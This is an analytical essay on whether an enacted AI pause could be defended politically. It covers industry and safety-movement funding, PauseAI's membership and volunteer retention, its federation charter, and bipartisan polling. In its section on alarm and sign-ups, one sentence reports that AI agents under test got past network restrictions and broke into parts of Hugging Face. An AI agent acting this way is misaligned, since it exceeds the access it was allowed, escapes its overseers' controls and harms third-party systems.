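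Protest groups have industry donors too. Pull the Plug's organizers told a reporter that the group's anonymous funder works in the AI industry, according to an article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, an Argentine site. The reporter wrote that tech insiders fund several campaigns against faster AI development. Because the funder is anonymous, Pull the Plug's members can't tell whether that person would lose money from a pause.

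### Public First Action and its super PACs

Public First Action, the nonprofit that Carson and Stewart started, is the largest channel for this money. It supports three super PACs. Public First backs candidates of either party, Jobs and Democracy backs Democrats, and Defending Our Values backs Republicans.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Neither gift may be used to influence federal, state or local elections, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced the second. The company did not mention this limit publicly when it made the first gift, and news outlets widely assumed the money would pay for campaign advertising. Anthropic disclosed the limit only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t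 be used to influence elections*.

Transformer concluded from the restriction that all of the $5.5 million in undisclosed gifts to the super PACs came from donors other than Anthropic. A few people gave to the super PACs directly, which made their names public, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported from federal filings that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made that gift in May. Other Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million in the same quarter, according to the Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million*. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X also gave.

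By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic's July gift brought the total above $100 million, of which the company had supplied at most about 40 percent. Public First reported spending more than $63 million on the midterms, about as much as it was known to have raised from everyone except Anthropic. Unless other donors have given a lot since July, much of the money left after the election is Anthropic's. Public First Action may spend it on public education and policy work, which a new pause would need, but a pause would stop Anthropic from training new models.

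### Leading the Future and its donors

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million. These four people's gifts equal more than half of the $140 million that the network announced as committed, so it too depends on a few donors. The investor Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, gave smaller amounts.

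In July the two networks said they had raised more than $200 million between them, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Their largest contest was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million to oppose Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

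The result changed what donors did on both sides. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organizers attributed to anger at the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and Conway said he would not give again, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First Action's fundraising is some evidence that a visible threat brings in money for AI safeguards, though a weak draft rule would be much less visible than $8 million of hostile advertising.

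A pause would also cost the industry's donors money, but they would have a financial reason to oppose it. If Andreessen or Brockman paid to weaken the pause and succeeded, their shares would rise in value. A shareholder who paid to defend the pause would be helping to keep the value of their own shares down. After advocates won a pause, Leading the Future's donors would therefore have more reason to give than before, and Public First's might have less.

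### What each network won in the midterms

Public First said it spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. The winners include Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI laws. The group had planned a broader effort. Carson told CNBC in July that it would spend in 50 to 60 races.

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit published its tally. Its higher success rate is weak evidence of influence, because it spent mostly in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal records for The Intercept, found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive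 race was the $4.8 million that two linked super PACs spent supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had mocked her as "Data Center Darline."

The networks' own figures total about $117 million, while a tracker that Stan cites counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The larger sum probably includes state races and advertising that the tracker left out. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, put more than $445 million into the election, well above either figure.

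These results help a pause less than they help milder rules. Public First campaigned for safeguards such as transparency and testing, and not all of its winning candidates ran on a halt. Leading the Future can also still obstruct legislation without a Senate majority because, as its spokesman pointed out, AI regulation needs 60 votes there. Repealing a pause would also take 60 votes, so the network would do better to spend on the Senate's vote to confirm a secretary, which needs only a simple majority. Leading the Future has a little over $20 million left and intends to spend again in 2028, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

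### The dispute over accepting the money

The Future of Life Institute refuses donations from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI. Astralis, a foundation that funds AI safety work mainly in Europe and Asia, also turns down gifts from employees of the major AI companies, but still expected to reach about $100 million in 2026. Organizations can therefore refuse such money and still operate on a large scale, at least if they have rich donors elsewhere. The institute can afford to refuse it because Buterin's gift was in cryptocurrency.

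The main argument for refusing an AI company's money is independence. An advocate who depends on it may hesitate to criticize the company, and opponents can describe the whole campaign as the company's attempt to hold back its rivals. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats both networks as parts of a single industry effort, to which AI companies and a few executives and investors gave over $180 million. The networks' policies give that view some support. Both favor some safeguards, including protections for children, and Leading the Future supported the final version of New York's AI law after the governor had weakened it. Carson would accept a federal law that overrides state laws if it were comprehensive enough.

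Cohen told Transformer that he gave to counteract the industry's political spending, particularly that of the OpenAI-linked super PAC. Anthropic's backing may also reassure politicians that they can support strict rules without industry money ending their careers. In April Transformer suggested that the restriction on Anthropic's gift might make the network a "paper tiger", but by November Public First had reported spending more than its rival. The case for accepting the money is stronger for elections than for defending a pause. In an election, a group needs to match its opponents' spending for a few months. Once a pause became law, the group would have to keep paying staff for years and might have to oppose its own donor over a rule.

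Restrictions on a gift only partly solve this. Anthropic's $40 million can't go to elections, but it can pay for research and public education, which frees other donors' money for the super PACs. The line between education and campaigning is also unclear. Public First Action ran an advertisement praising Rep. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. The ad may not count as campaigning under tax rules because it did not tell anyone how to vote.

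### Whether Anthropic would support a pause that bound it

Amodei has urged the industry to slow down, an idea he calls pacing. Anthropic has publicly supported some limits on its own business, but the law it describes is narrower than the Sanders bill. In its July announcement, the company proposed giving governments a way to "slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It also called for mandatory tests, independent evaluation and civil penalties. A government with those powers would judge each model before release, while the Sanders bill would stop training above the threshold whether or not a model had failed a test.

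Anthropic has come closer to endorsing a halt. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a Substack essay, Anthropic's policy institute recommended in June that the world preserve "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", three days after the company confidentially filed its first papers to sell shares. This is weaker than endorsing a pause, because the company could support the option while arguing that the time to use it had not come.

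As Mowshowitz reads its October filing, Anthropic committed to hosting outside evaluators but would not slow down alone, because the other parts of pacing had to be industry-wide. A US statute would partly meet that condition by binding Anthropic's American rivals, but it would not bind Chinese developers, and in July Anthropic called America's lead over its competitors "tenuous". The company could therefore support a treaty and still oppose a domestic pause.

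The filing also points to a harder conflict with the Sanders bill. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's central business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building better ones, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. The bill would permanently ban systems that can modify their own functions. Depending on how the department defined that phrase, the ban could outlaw Anthropic's plan. The company might accept a temporary pause that applied to everyone and still fight the permanent ban in the same bill.

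Outside shareholders could not easily force the company to act, since the founders would together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A founder could give away 98 percent of their shares and still have a say in how the founders vote as a group. Selling or donating shares would protect the founders' gifts from a fall in the share price, but they would still be running a company that the pause restricted. Anthropic has not said how it would respond to a lower computing threshold or a strict draft rule. An advocacy group that relied on Anthropic's money might find out only when the department published a draft rule, with a few months left to look for another donor.

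## How many members there are and how committed they are

A pause group that lost its main donor could carry on for a while if enough people worked for it without pay. Volunteers can meet a senator's staff or call about a clause in a spending bill, and a fall in AI shares would not stop them. The groups calling for a pause or a prohibition have collected well over 100,000 names. Probably hundreds of people, or at most a few thousand, would keep working through a year of rulemaking. Nearly all the figures come from the groups themselves, often in appeals for money.

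### From petition signers to local leaders

The weakest tie to a campaign is a signature, which takes a minute and commits the signer to nothing. Newsletter readers have at least agreed to hear from the group again. Members of an online forum join discussions, volunteers give hours, and dues payers give money regularly and must keep deciding whether to renew. Trained local leaders have the strongest tie, because other people depend on them to turn up.

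| Tie | Group and figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Petition signer | Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement: over 100,000 | End of 2025 |
| Newsletter reader | ControlAI: about 100,000, from one person's memory | Mid-2026 |
| Online-forum member | PauseAI Global: over 2,000 | Undated, before 2026 |
| Volunteer | PauseAI Global: about 200 applications a month | June 2026 |
| Dues payer | PauseAI France: over 100 | June 2026 |
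| Dues payer, at least in part | Pull the Plug: about 300 members | October 2026 |
| Trained local leader | PauseAI Global: about 80 people at a training conference | February 2026 |
| Trained local leader | PauseAI US: over 50 local groups in 25 states | Undated, probably mid-2026 or later |

The ControlAI figure is the least certain, because it comes from a commenter on the June appeal by da Rui and Fournes who was recalling it and was not sure of it. ControlAI also counts legislators, and more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign by the end of 2025, but their signatures are weak evidence of how many voters would call their offices.

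PauseAI has far fewer active volunteers than online members. When it had more than 2,000 people on Discord, the chat service it uses as a forum, it had a little over 100 volunteers. Joseph Miller, director of the UK chapter, estimated in the first half of 2026 that about 100 volunteers there would fairly reliably come to an event when asked, and that about 20 gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes. London has more PauseAI members than any other city, so most other chapters are probably smaller. Miller would like 10,000 volunteers, enough for about 15 in each parliamentary constituency.

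PauseAI Global had more than 15 national groups in June and was in 17 countries by early October. France has the strongest chapter, with about a hundred paying members and ten local groups started in the first half of 2026. Dues probably cover little of its payroll, since a hundred people giving €10 a month would raise €12,000 a year, less than one full-time salary at the French minimum wage. Pull the Plug raises money from memberships, foundations and individual gifts, according to its *About Us* page, but does not publish how many of its 300 members pay.

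In the United States, where a pause law would need defending, PauseAI US reports that it has "founded" over 50 local groups, though some may have since become inactive. Three employees support all of them. The organization has also held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted more than 5,000 calls and emails. That is an average of about nine messages for each of the 535 members of Congress since the organization began, which may be fewer than a member hears from opponents of a pause in one morning.

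### The London marches of February and November

March turnout is one of the few measures that outsiders can check. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people walking from OpenAI's London office to those of Google and Meta on February 28, 2026. *Scream if you want to move slower!*, a reporter's account in Transformer, also put the peak at about 300, and gave Pull the Plug's estimate of 500 for the whole day, including a discussion afterward. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people.

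On November 21, hundreds marched from near the BBC to Downing Street, according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). Yeni Şafak also reported hundreds, but the two Turkish outlets seem to have used the same agency report. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, so we can't tell from these reports whether turnout at the marches grew.

The marches also had different organizers. PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug ran the February march together and thought each had brought about half the crowd, so PauseAI's share was perhaps 150. PauseAI UK organized the November march, and if it drew 300 people, PauseAI had doubled its own turnout in nine months. That would be respectable growth, though slow for a time when AI safety was leading the news. Pull the Plug planned a separate march for December 5, starting at the same BBC building, with blocs for climate,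 anti-racist and trade union groups, according to its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*.

Turnout also depends on how much work a few people put in. Miller said one London protest in early 2025 was small because he was busy and did little to organize it. A Berlin rally in September was one of the first of its kind in Germany. Walsroder Zeitung covered it in *PauseAI* (2026), under a headline asking why worry about AI brings so few people onto the streets.

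### Mobilizing and organizing

The political scientist Hahrie Han distinguishes between mobilizing people and organizing them. A group that mobilizes asks as many people as possible for one small, easy action, such as a signature or an email. A group that organizes gives people responsibility, trains them and expects them to recruit and train others.

Han tested the difference in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), a study of two national associations, one environmental and one in health care. She compared highly active local chapters with less active ones in similar communities, and ran field experiments with the associations. The most active chapters did both kinds of work. Less active ones either only mobilized or relied on what Han called lone wolves, a few experts who did everything themselves. The comparison covers few chapters, and Han measured how active people were rather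 than whether they won anything. A good leader may also have made a chapter both more active and more inclined to train people.

A pause would need all three approaches at different times. Lone wolves could write the technical comments on draft rules, and mobilizing would suit a fight over a spending clause. PauseAI's Activoice tool now lets a supporter send a personalized email to a representative in under a minute. In February, twelve chapters jointly sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. Organizing is slower and would have to happen before a win, because it develops people who will still respond to requests two years later.

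PauseAI describes its method as organizing. In Germany, a volunteer who manages local groups full-time finds a possible leader in a city, plans the first event with local people, travels there and helps with flyers. The new group then joins a monthly call with the others. The national chapter tries to keep the group going if its leader leaves, because in PauseAI's first years chapters sometimes ended when one or two people got busy or moved away.

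Da Rui and Fournes support this approach with research on Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign that took mostly white Northern students to Mississippi to register Black voters. Doug McAdam (1986) compared applicants who went with accepted applicants who withdrew. Both groups believed in the cause, but those who went had more friends among the other participants and more experience of activism. In a follow-up about twenty years after the summer, McAdam found that they were still more politically active. They had also been more active beforehand, so the summer may not fully explain the difference. Still, the findings suggest that a campaign should worry less about how strongly its members believe in a pause than about whether they know each other.

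### Why member federations gave way to professional staff

PauseAI is building a kind of organization that most American advocacy groups have abandoned. Theda Skocpol's *Diminished Democracy* (2003) traces US voluntary associations from the early republic to the 1990s. She and her colleagues identified 58 that had at some time enrolled at least 1 percent of American adults, or 1 percent of men or women if they admitted only one sex. Most were federations, with local chapters that sent delegates to state and national bodies. Members paid dues, ran meetings and learned to hold office.

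From the 1960s these federations shrank, while the number of national associations rose from roughly 6,000 in 1959 to more than 20,000 by 1990. Many of the new ones had a professional staff in Washington and either a mailing list or no members at all. Skocpol gives several reasons. Younger people rejected associations that had excluded Black Americans or separated men from women. The women who had run many of the chapters took paid jobs. Foundations offered grants, associations could raise money from strangers by direct mail, and Congress and the agencies gave lobbyists more to do. A leader who could get a hearing with a grant and a press release had little reason to spend years building chapters.

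The American Legion, a veterans' federation, shows what the older kind of membership group could do after a win. It helped draft the GI Bill of 1944 and pressed Congress to pass it, and its local posts then helped veterans claim the benefits. Its members had a personal stake in the law and met regularly for other reasons, such as company and help in hard times. PauseAI's members have fewer such reasons to meet, and a pause that worked would produce nothing they could see.

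Skocpol has strong evidence that the large federations declined, but weaker evidence of the harm this did. She chose associations that grew very large and left out the many federations that failed early, so her study cannot show how likely a new one is to succeed. PauseAI's whole federation would also be tiny by her standard of one percent of American adults, which is now more than 2.6 million people.

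### Alarm and the rate of sign-ups

PauseAI gains people fastest when the news is frightening. In June it was receiving 200 applications a month, or about 46 a week. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Formosa Deportiva reported that 681 people signed up to volunteer that week, which is almost 15 times the June rate. The Croatian article *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, on srednja.hr, credits the figure to the Guardian, so the two articles are one piece of evidence.

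In the same week, Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reported a much larger number, saying that "tens of thousands" had signed up to the British campaign within days. Foot did not explain what signing up involved, but they had probably joined a mailing list or signed a petition. If there were 20,000 of them, about one person volunteered worldwide for every 29 who signed up in Britain.

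Alarm can also produce deep commitment. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who put her degree on hold to work against AI risk and helped organize an emergency protest after Coxon's warning. Miller suspended a doctorate at Oxford to run the UK chapter, and Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads the German one, gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics. PauseAI depends heavily on people like these, but they interrupted their lives for an emergency, and a pause law would give them a good reason to go back.

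### A model of membership after a win

A simple model shows how quickly a group could shrink if a win reassured the public. The dropout rate and the fall in recruits are assumptions, since no pause group has published figures for either.

Let r be the number of people who join each week and d the share of members who drop out each week. Then:

members next week = members this week × (1 − d) + r

Membership stops changing when as many people leave as join, which happens at r/d. With 50 recruits a week, close to PauseAI's rate in June, and a dropout rate of 2 percent, membership settles at 50/0.02 = 2,500. Now suppose that a pause becomes law and recruits fall to 10 a week. Membership moves toward 10/0.02 = 500, and after t weeks it is:

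members = 500 + 2,000 × 0.98ᵗ

Half the gap closes in about 34 weeks, leaving 1,500 members. About 1,200 are left after a year, and the new department might not have finished its rules by then.

Dropout matters more than it first appears to, because it affects both how large a group is before a win and how fast it shrinks afterward:

| Weekly dropout | Members before the win | Members one year later | Eventual level |
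|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5,000 | 3,370 | 1,000 |
| 2 percent | 2,500 | 1,200 | 500 |
| 4 percent | 1,250 | 370 | 250 |

Cutting dropout from 2 percent to 1 percent leaves nearly three times as many members a year after the win. Sudden surges help much less. The week of Coxon's warning brought in about 630 more people than a normal week, and at 2 percent dropout only about 220 would remain a year later. People who join in a panic may well leave faster.

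PauseAI hopes that members will recruit their friends. If every 200 members brought in one person a week, they would replace a quarter of the 2 percent of members who drop out each week. Membership would then settle at about 3,300 before the win and 670 after it, and would take 46 weeks to fall halfway from the first level to the second.

The model probably overestimates how many members would stay, because it keeps dropout constant and a win would probably raise it. But it underestimates how many people might join. If opponents proposed a rule so weak that it made the news, another 681 people might sign up in a week, which is more than half the 1,200 who had stayed. The newcomers could send emails at once, but they would need training to write a technical comment or run a local group, and da Rui and Fournes say that newcomers to the federation were already arriving faster than it could take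 them in.

Groups could test the model by recording when each person joined and when they were last active. The most useful comparison would be between the 681 people who joined in the week of Coxon's warning and those who joined in a quiet week in June. If a larger share of the June recruits were still active in March 2027, that would suggest alarm is a poor source of lasting members. The renewal rate among French dues payers would measure dropout more reliably, since lapsed payments are easier to count than lost interest. Sign-ups in the weeks after a company announced a voluntary halt would give an early, limited indication of how people respond to reassurance. PauseAI had no way to track participation until its first Activoice campaign, and in June it was still setting up a database of contacts, so its records probably go back less than a year.

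### Members who came for other reasons

Many members worry less about human extinction than the leaders do. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the June appeal, estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other harms from AI. The director said the chapter still focuses on extinction when it talks to politicians and journalists. This is one person's impression of one fairly small chapter, but it fits what reporters have seen elsewhere. In February Transformer found marchers talking about data centers and water, a musician who wanted licenses for legitimate uses of AI, and illustrators who objected to companies copying their work. People who spoke to Miller outside a London subway station in the autumn brought up cognitive decline in schools and sloppy work in offices.

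PauseAI recruits some of these people on purpose. A campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with unemployment and leads on to catastrophic risk. Da Rui and Fournes say that marchers worried about present harms came around to the demand for a pause "of their own accord" in the discussion after the February march. One person who was there disagreed, saying that each table listed its concerns, somebody read out a longer list at the end, and the organizing groups had agreed on the demand for a pause before the march began. It is therefore unclear how many people PauseAI converts.

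Members who joined over concerns other than extinction could make a group more or less durable after a win. The Sanders bill would leave existing models on sale, so the data centers and the chatbots that illustrators and teachers complain about would keep running. People who joined over those harms would still have something to protest, and they might be slower to leave than members who feared extinction and now felt safe. But they would have little reason to care whether the threshold stood at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations. If PauseAI asked them to spend a year on that question, some would leave for groups closer to their own concerns. Others might stay and press PauseAI to take up those concerns, which would take time away from work on the pause.

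### The federation charter

PauseAI wrote its charter partly to prevent that kind of drift. Every chapter adopts the same core values, mission, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. It can add to these but not contradict them, and otherwise runs its own affairs. The global team licenses the PauseAI name to chapters and can withdraw the license. The team is taking control of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters use, though it had not finished by June. Local groups pass regional press requests to their national chapter, and important ones go to the global communications director. Each member signs the code of conduct.

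The charter would stop a chapter from turning PauseAI into a campaign against data centers, but it would offer less protection against failures of the global team itself. Around twenty people used to lead PauseAI, with different ones attending each meeting. The paid executive team that replaced them reports to a board, while senior volunteers and chapter leaders advise through a council. Decisions are faster, but the members the team asks to make sacrifices have no obvious way to overrule it. It is also unclear who would enforce the charter if the team ran out of money. Chapters would still exist, but nobody would be paid to withdraw a license or keep the shared tools working.

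PauseAI also forbids illegal protest and publicly breaks with anyone who advocates violence, and it has lost some of its most determined members as a result. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Guido Reichstadter met Sam Kirchner through PauseAI. The two shared an interest in direct action, and Reichstadter later helped found Stop AI in San Francisco. Pull the Plug also uses direct action, and in early autumn its members interrupted a London industry dinner that an Nvidia executive was due to address. Fournes calls such tactics "extremely counterproductive" because they let AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal. That risk would be greater after a win, when opponents would be looking for reasons to reopen the law.

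### The objection that others would take over the movement

A commenter on the June appeal, who supports a halt, passed on an objection from a private group chat that a mass movement creates a lot of political will, which better-organized interests use for their own purposes. This could be worse than having no movement, for example if regulation protected the leading AI companies from competitors or left China alone in the lead. The objection's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 after farmers and merchants campaigned against the railroads. Some historians argue that the railroads came to use the commission to limit competition.

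Other commenters replied that the commission is a warning about regulators, however they are created, and that unregulated competition might be even worse. The first commenter partly agreed but thought that private negotiation is harder to hijack than a public movement.

PauseAI agreed that the danger is real and argued that good design can reduce it. A clear demand makes tampering easy to notice, and a federation has no single point that an opponent can capture. Members who know the industry's methods can also warn each other. For example, a volunteer proposed that PauseAI draw up ethical investment guidelines that account for how much companies contribute to catastrophic risk. Within minutes, a representative of another chapter who had worked on climate campaigns pointed out that companies could turn such a scheme into a sham, and gave examples from greenwashing.

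The reply is more convincing about winning a pause than about defending one, because the name "Pause AI" doesn't specify which safety rules would justify ending it. Companies could endorse weak rules, announce that the pause had achieved its purpose and invite its supporters to celebrate. PauseAI leaves detailed policy to other organizations, so its members would need to know quickly whose judgment of the rules to trust. One commenter suggested making the official source of the movement's demands obvious to outsiders. PauseAI Germany has done something similar by giving policymakers one lobbyist to contact, who works closely with ControlAI.

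### The rift over PauseAI US

Politicians and donors easily confuse PauseAI Global with PauseAI US, the separate group that Elmore leads. A critic commenting on the June appeal wrote that Elmore had repeatedly attacked him personally on social media for attending a conference that Anthropic employees also attended. He listed other targets, including staff of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and said he had asked both PauseAI organizations to object but neither had. He also thought the appeal should have described how closely the two organizations were once linked.

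Staff of PauseAI US defended telling people who join AI companies that the work is morally wrong. They added that the group's main effort was getting volunteers across the country to meet with congressional offices. A prospective donor who read through Elmore's posts found much of the confrontation useful. The critic still recommended PauseAI US to donors who shared its values, though he would not give to either organization. Da Rui and her colleagues left it to Fournes, who was on leave, to answer in full.

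Whoever is right, the quarrel could weaken the defense of a pause in the United States. PauseAI Global's charter appears not to bind PauseAI US, so the federation cannot use its powers over chapters to settle the dispute. Americans for Responsible Innovation has Washington lobbyists, whose help volunteers would need in a fight over a draft rule or a spending clause. If its staff would not work with PauseAI US, the lobbyists who know which committee is about to act and the volunteers who can get voters to call it might have no reliable way to reach each other.

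## Support from both political parties

A pause that only one party wanted would soon face a Congress or a president from the other. The House, the Senate or the presidency switched parties in every national election from 2006 to 2026 except 2012.

In late 2026, support for a pause appears broad among voters but narrow among the legislators who would have to keep it in force. Many Republican voters want AI development slowed or stopped for a time, and a few conservative groups have signed statements alongside progressive ones. But press reports name no Republican among the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

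### How laws fare when control changes

*After Enactment* (2010), by Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, estimates the yearly risk of ending for federal domestic programs created from 1971 to 2003. It reports that the risk rose as the partisan makeup of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that had created the program. Most of these programs gave out money, and the recipients could lobby to keep it. A pause would have no recipients, so it may be more vulnerable to changes in Congress than the programs in the study, although it would not lapse for lack of money.

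Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan studied how long major laws lasted before Congress significantly amended them. Their *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) found that Congress was more likely to amend laws it had passed under divided government, when one party held the White House and the other at least one chamber. One plausible reason is that these laws are compromises, and each side later tries to recover what it gave up. A pause enacted in 2027 or 2028 would be a law of this kind. Votes from both parties might be enough to enact it, but Congress might still change its terms before long.

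The 60 votes that a repeal needs in the Senate would not protect an agency's funding. Three Republican senators voted for the 2010 law that created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The law gave the bureau a guaranteed income from the Federal Reserve so that it would not have to ask Congress for money every year. In 2025 a Republican Congress cut the limit on that income from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses, using budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. If advocates secured the same kind of income for a Department of Artificial Intelligence, a later majority could cut it in the same way.

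A prohibition can also end because nobody renews it. In 1994 a mostly Democratic coalition passed a ten-year ban on making many semiautomatic weapons for civilian sale. Republicans controlled Congress in 2004 and let the ban expire. The pause in the Sanders bill could also end without a repeal, once the department had its staff and rules in place.

### What voters tell pollsters about a pause

In September 2026, Data for Progress, a polling firm that works mainly for progressive causes, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders bill. The question described a proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligent programs permanently. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and 63 percent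 among Republicans. If the sample was random and a third of it was Republican, the margin of error on the Republican figure would be about 4.5 points, which still leaves a clear majority.

Support for a pause falls when pollsters offer a milder alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11, with a margin of 4.2 points, and asked them to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21. About 69 percent of Republicans chose the standards over the ban, compared with about 64 percent of Democrats, judging from the order of the institute's chart.

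In most of its questions, the institute, which does research on AI policy, included the strongest objection to each option, so these answers are probably firmer than replies to a single favorable description. It also compared an identically worded ban on local data centers with two alternatives. Support for the ban was 57 percent when the alternative was data centers with no AI rules, and 38 percent when it was data centers with guardrails.

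Opponents of an enacted pause would probably campaign for standards rather than for no regulation, and on these figures about three times as many voters would choose standards as would choose a ban. Advocates would then need to persuade people that the proposed standards were too weak, which is harder to argue than the case that won the pause.

People who voted for Trump in 2024 were about evenly divided in a Politico poll that offered another pair of choices. One was that AI is already good enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, and the other was that development should continue for its significant benefits, as Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* describes them. Public First, a research firm that shares only its name with Carson's election network, interviewed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries from September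 13 to 15, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Among Trump's voters, 44 percent chose the pause and 40 percent chose to continue, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results. The US sample probably included 600 or 700 of these voters, too few for a four-point lead to mean much.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults conducted September 16 to 18, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, and most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. Their views did not closely follow party lines. A temporary halt above a computing threshold could be described as either slowing down or stopping.

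### Where Democrats and Republicans differ

The gap between the parties depends heavily on the question, as three more polls help show. YouGov (2026) asked around the start of June whether AI was advancing too quickly. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked much the same question in September, as the Associated Press reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). An October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, summarized in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, asked about the risk of human extinction. The table also includes a September question on how serious the risks are, from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

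| Statement | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control (AI Policy Institute, June) | 84% | 83% | 1 |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June) | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Support the pause and the superintelligence ban (Common Dreams, September) | 72% | 63% | 9 |
| High risk that AI leads to human extinction (The Pulse of NH, October) | 40% | 24% | 16 |
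| The risks of AI are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, September) | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |

Republicans are nearly as willing as Democrats to make companies prove that they can control a system, but they are much less alarmed, which may make their support for a pause less durable. Someone who agrees that AI should be under control but does not think the danger is very serious has little reason to call a senator about a spending clause. The agreement in the first row is also partly due to the question format, because people tend to agree with a reasonable statement when they are offered no alternative.

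The two questions about speed come closest to measuring change over time. The gap between the parties was 5 points at the start of June and about 25 in September. Two pollsters with different samples can easily differ by several points, but probably not by 20. Between the two polls, AI became a central issue in the midterm campaign, Sanders announced his bill and Trump spoke out against slowing development. Republicans may have moved toward his position. Another poll by either pollster with the same question would show whether they did.

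Voters often judge a policy by which party backs it. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed college students a generous or a strict welfare proposal and told some of them which party supported it. Students who knew the party's position followed it, even when the proposal went against their own ideology. Most of them believed they had judged the proposal on its merits. Data for Progress polled within days of the bill's announcement, when many Republicans probably did not know that Sanders, a democratic socialist, had written it. The 63 percent Republican support it found is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

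Neither party has yet won broad public trust on AI. About four in ten Americans trust neither party on the issue, according to the Los Angeles Times, and only about half of Republicans and Democrats think their own party would handle it better. Voters are less likely to follow their party's cues on a subject where they don't trust it.

### Statements signed by groups on the left and right

The Future of Life Institute has done the most to bring conservative and progressive groups together. In October 2025 it published the Superintelligence Statement, a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The first signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the conservative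 broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. They signed as individuals, so the statement committed no organization's members or money. It also names no agency, penalty or computing threshold, the points on which Bannon and Rice would be most likely to disagree.

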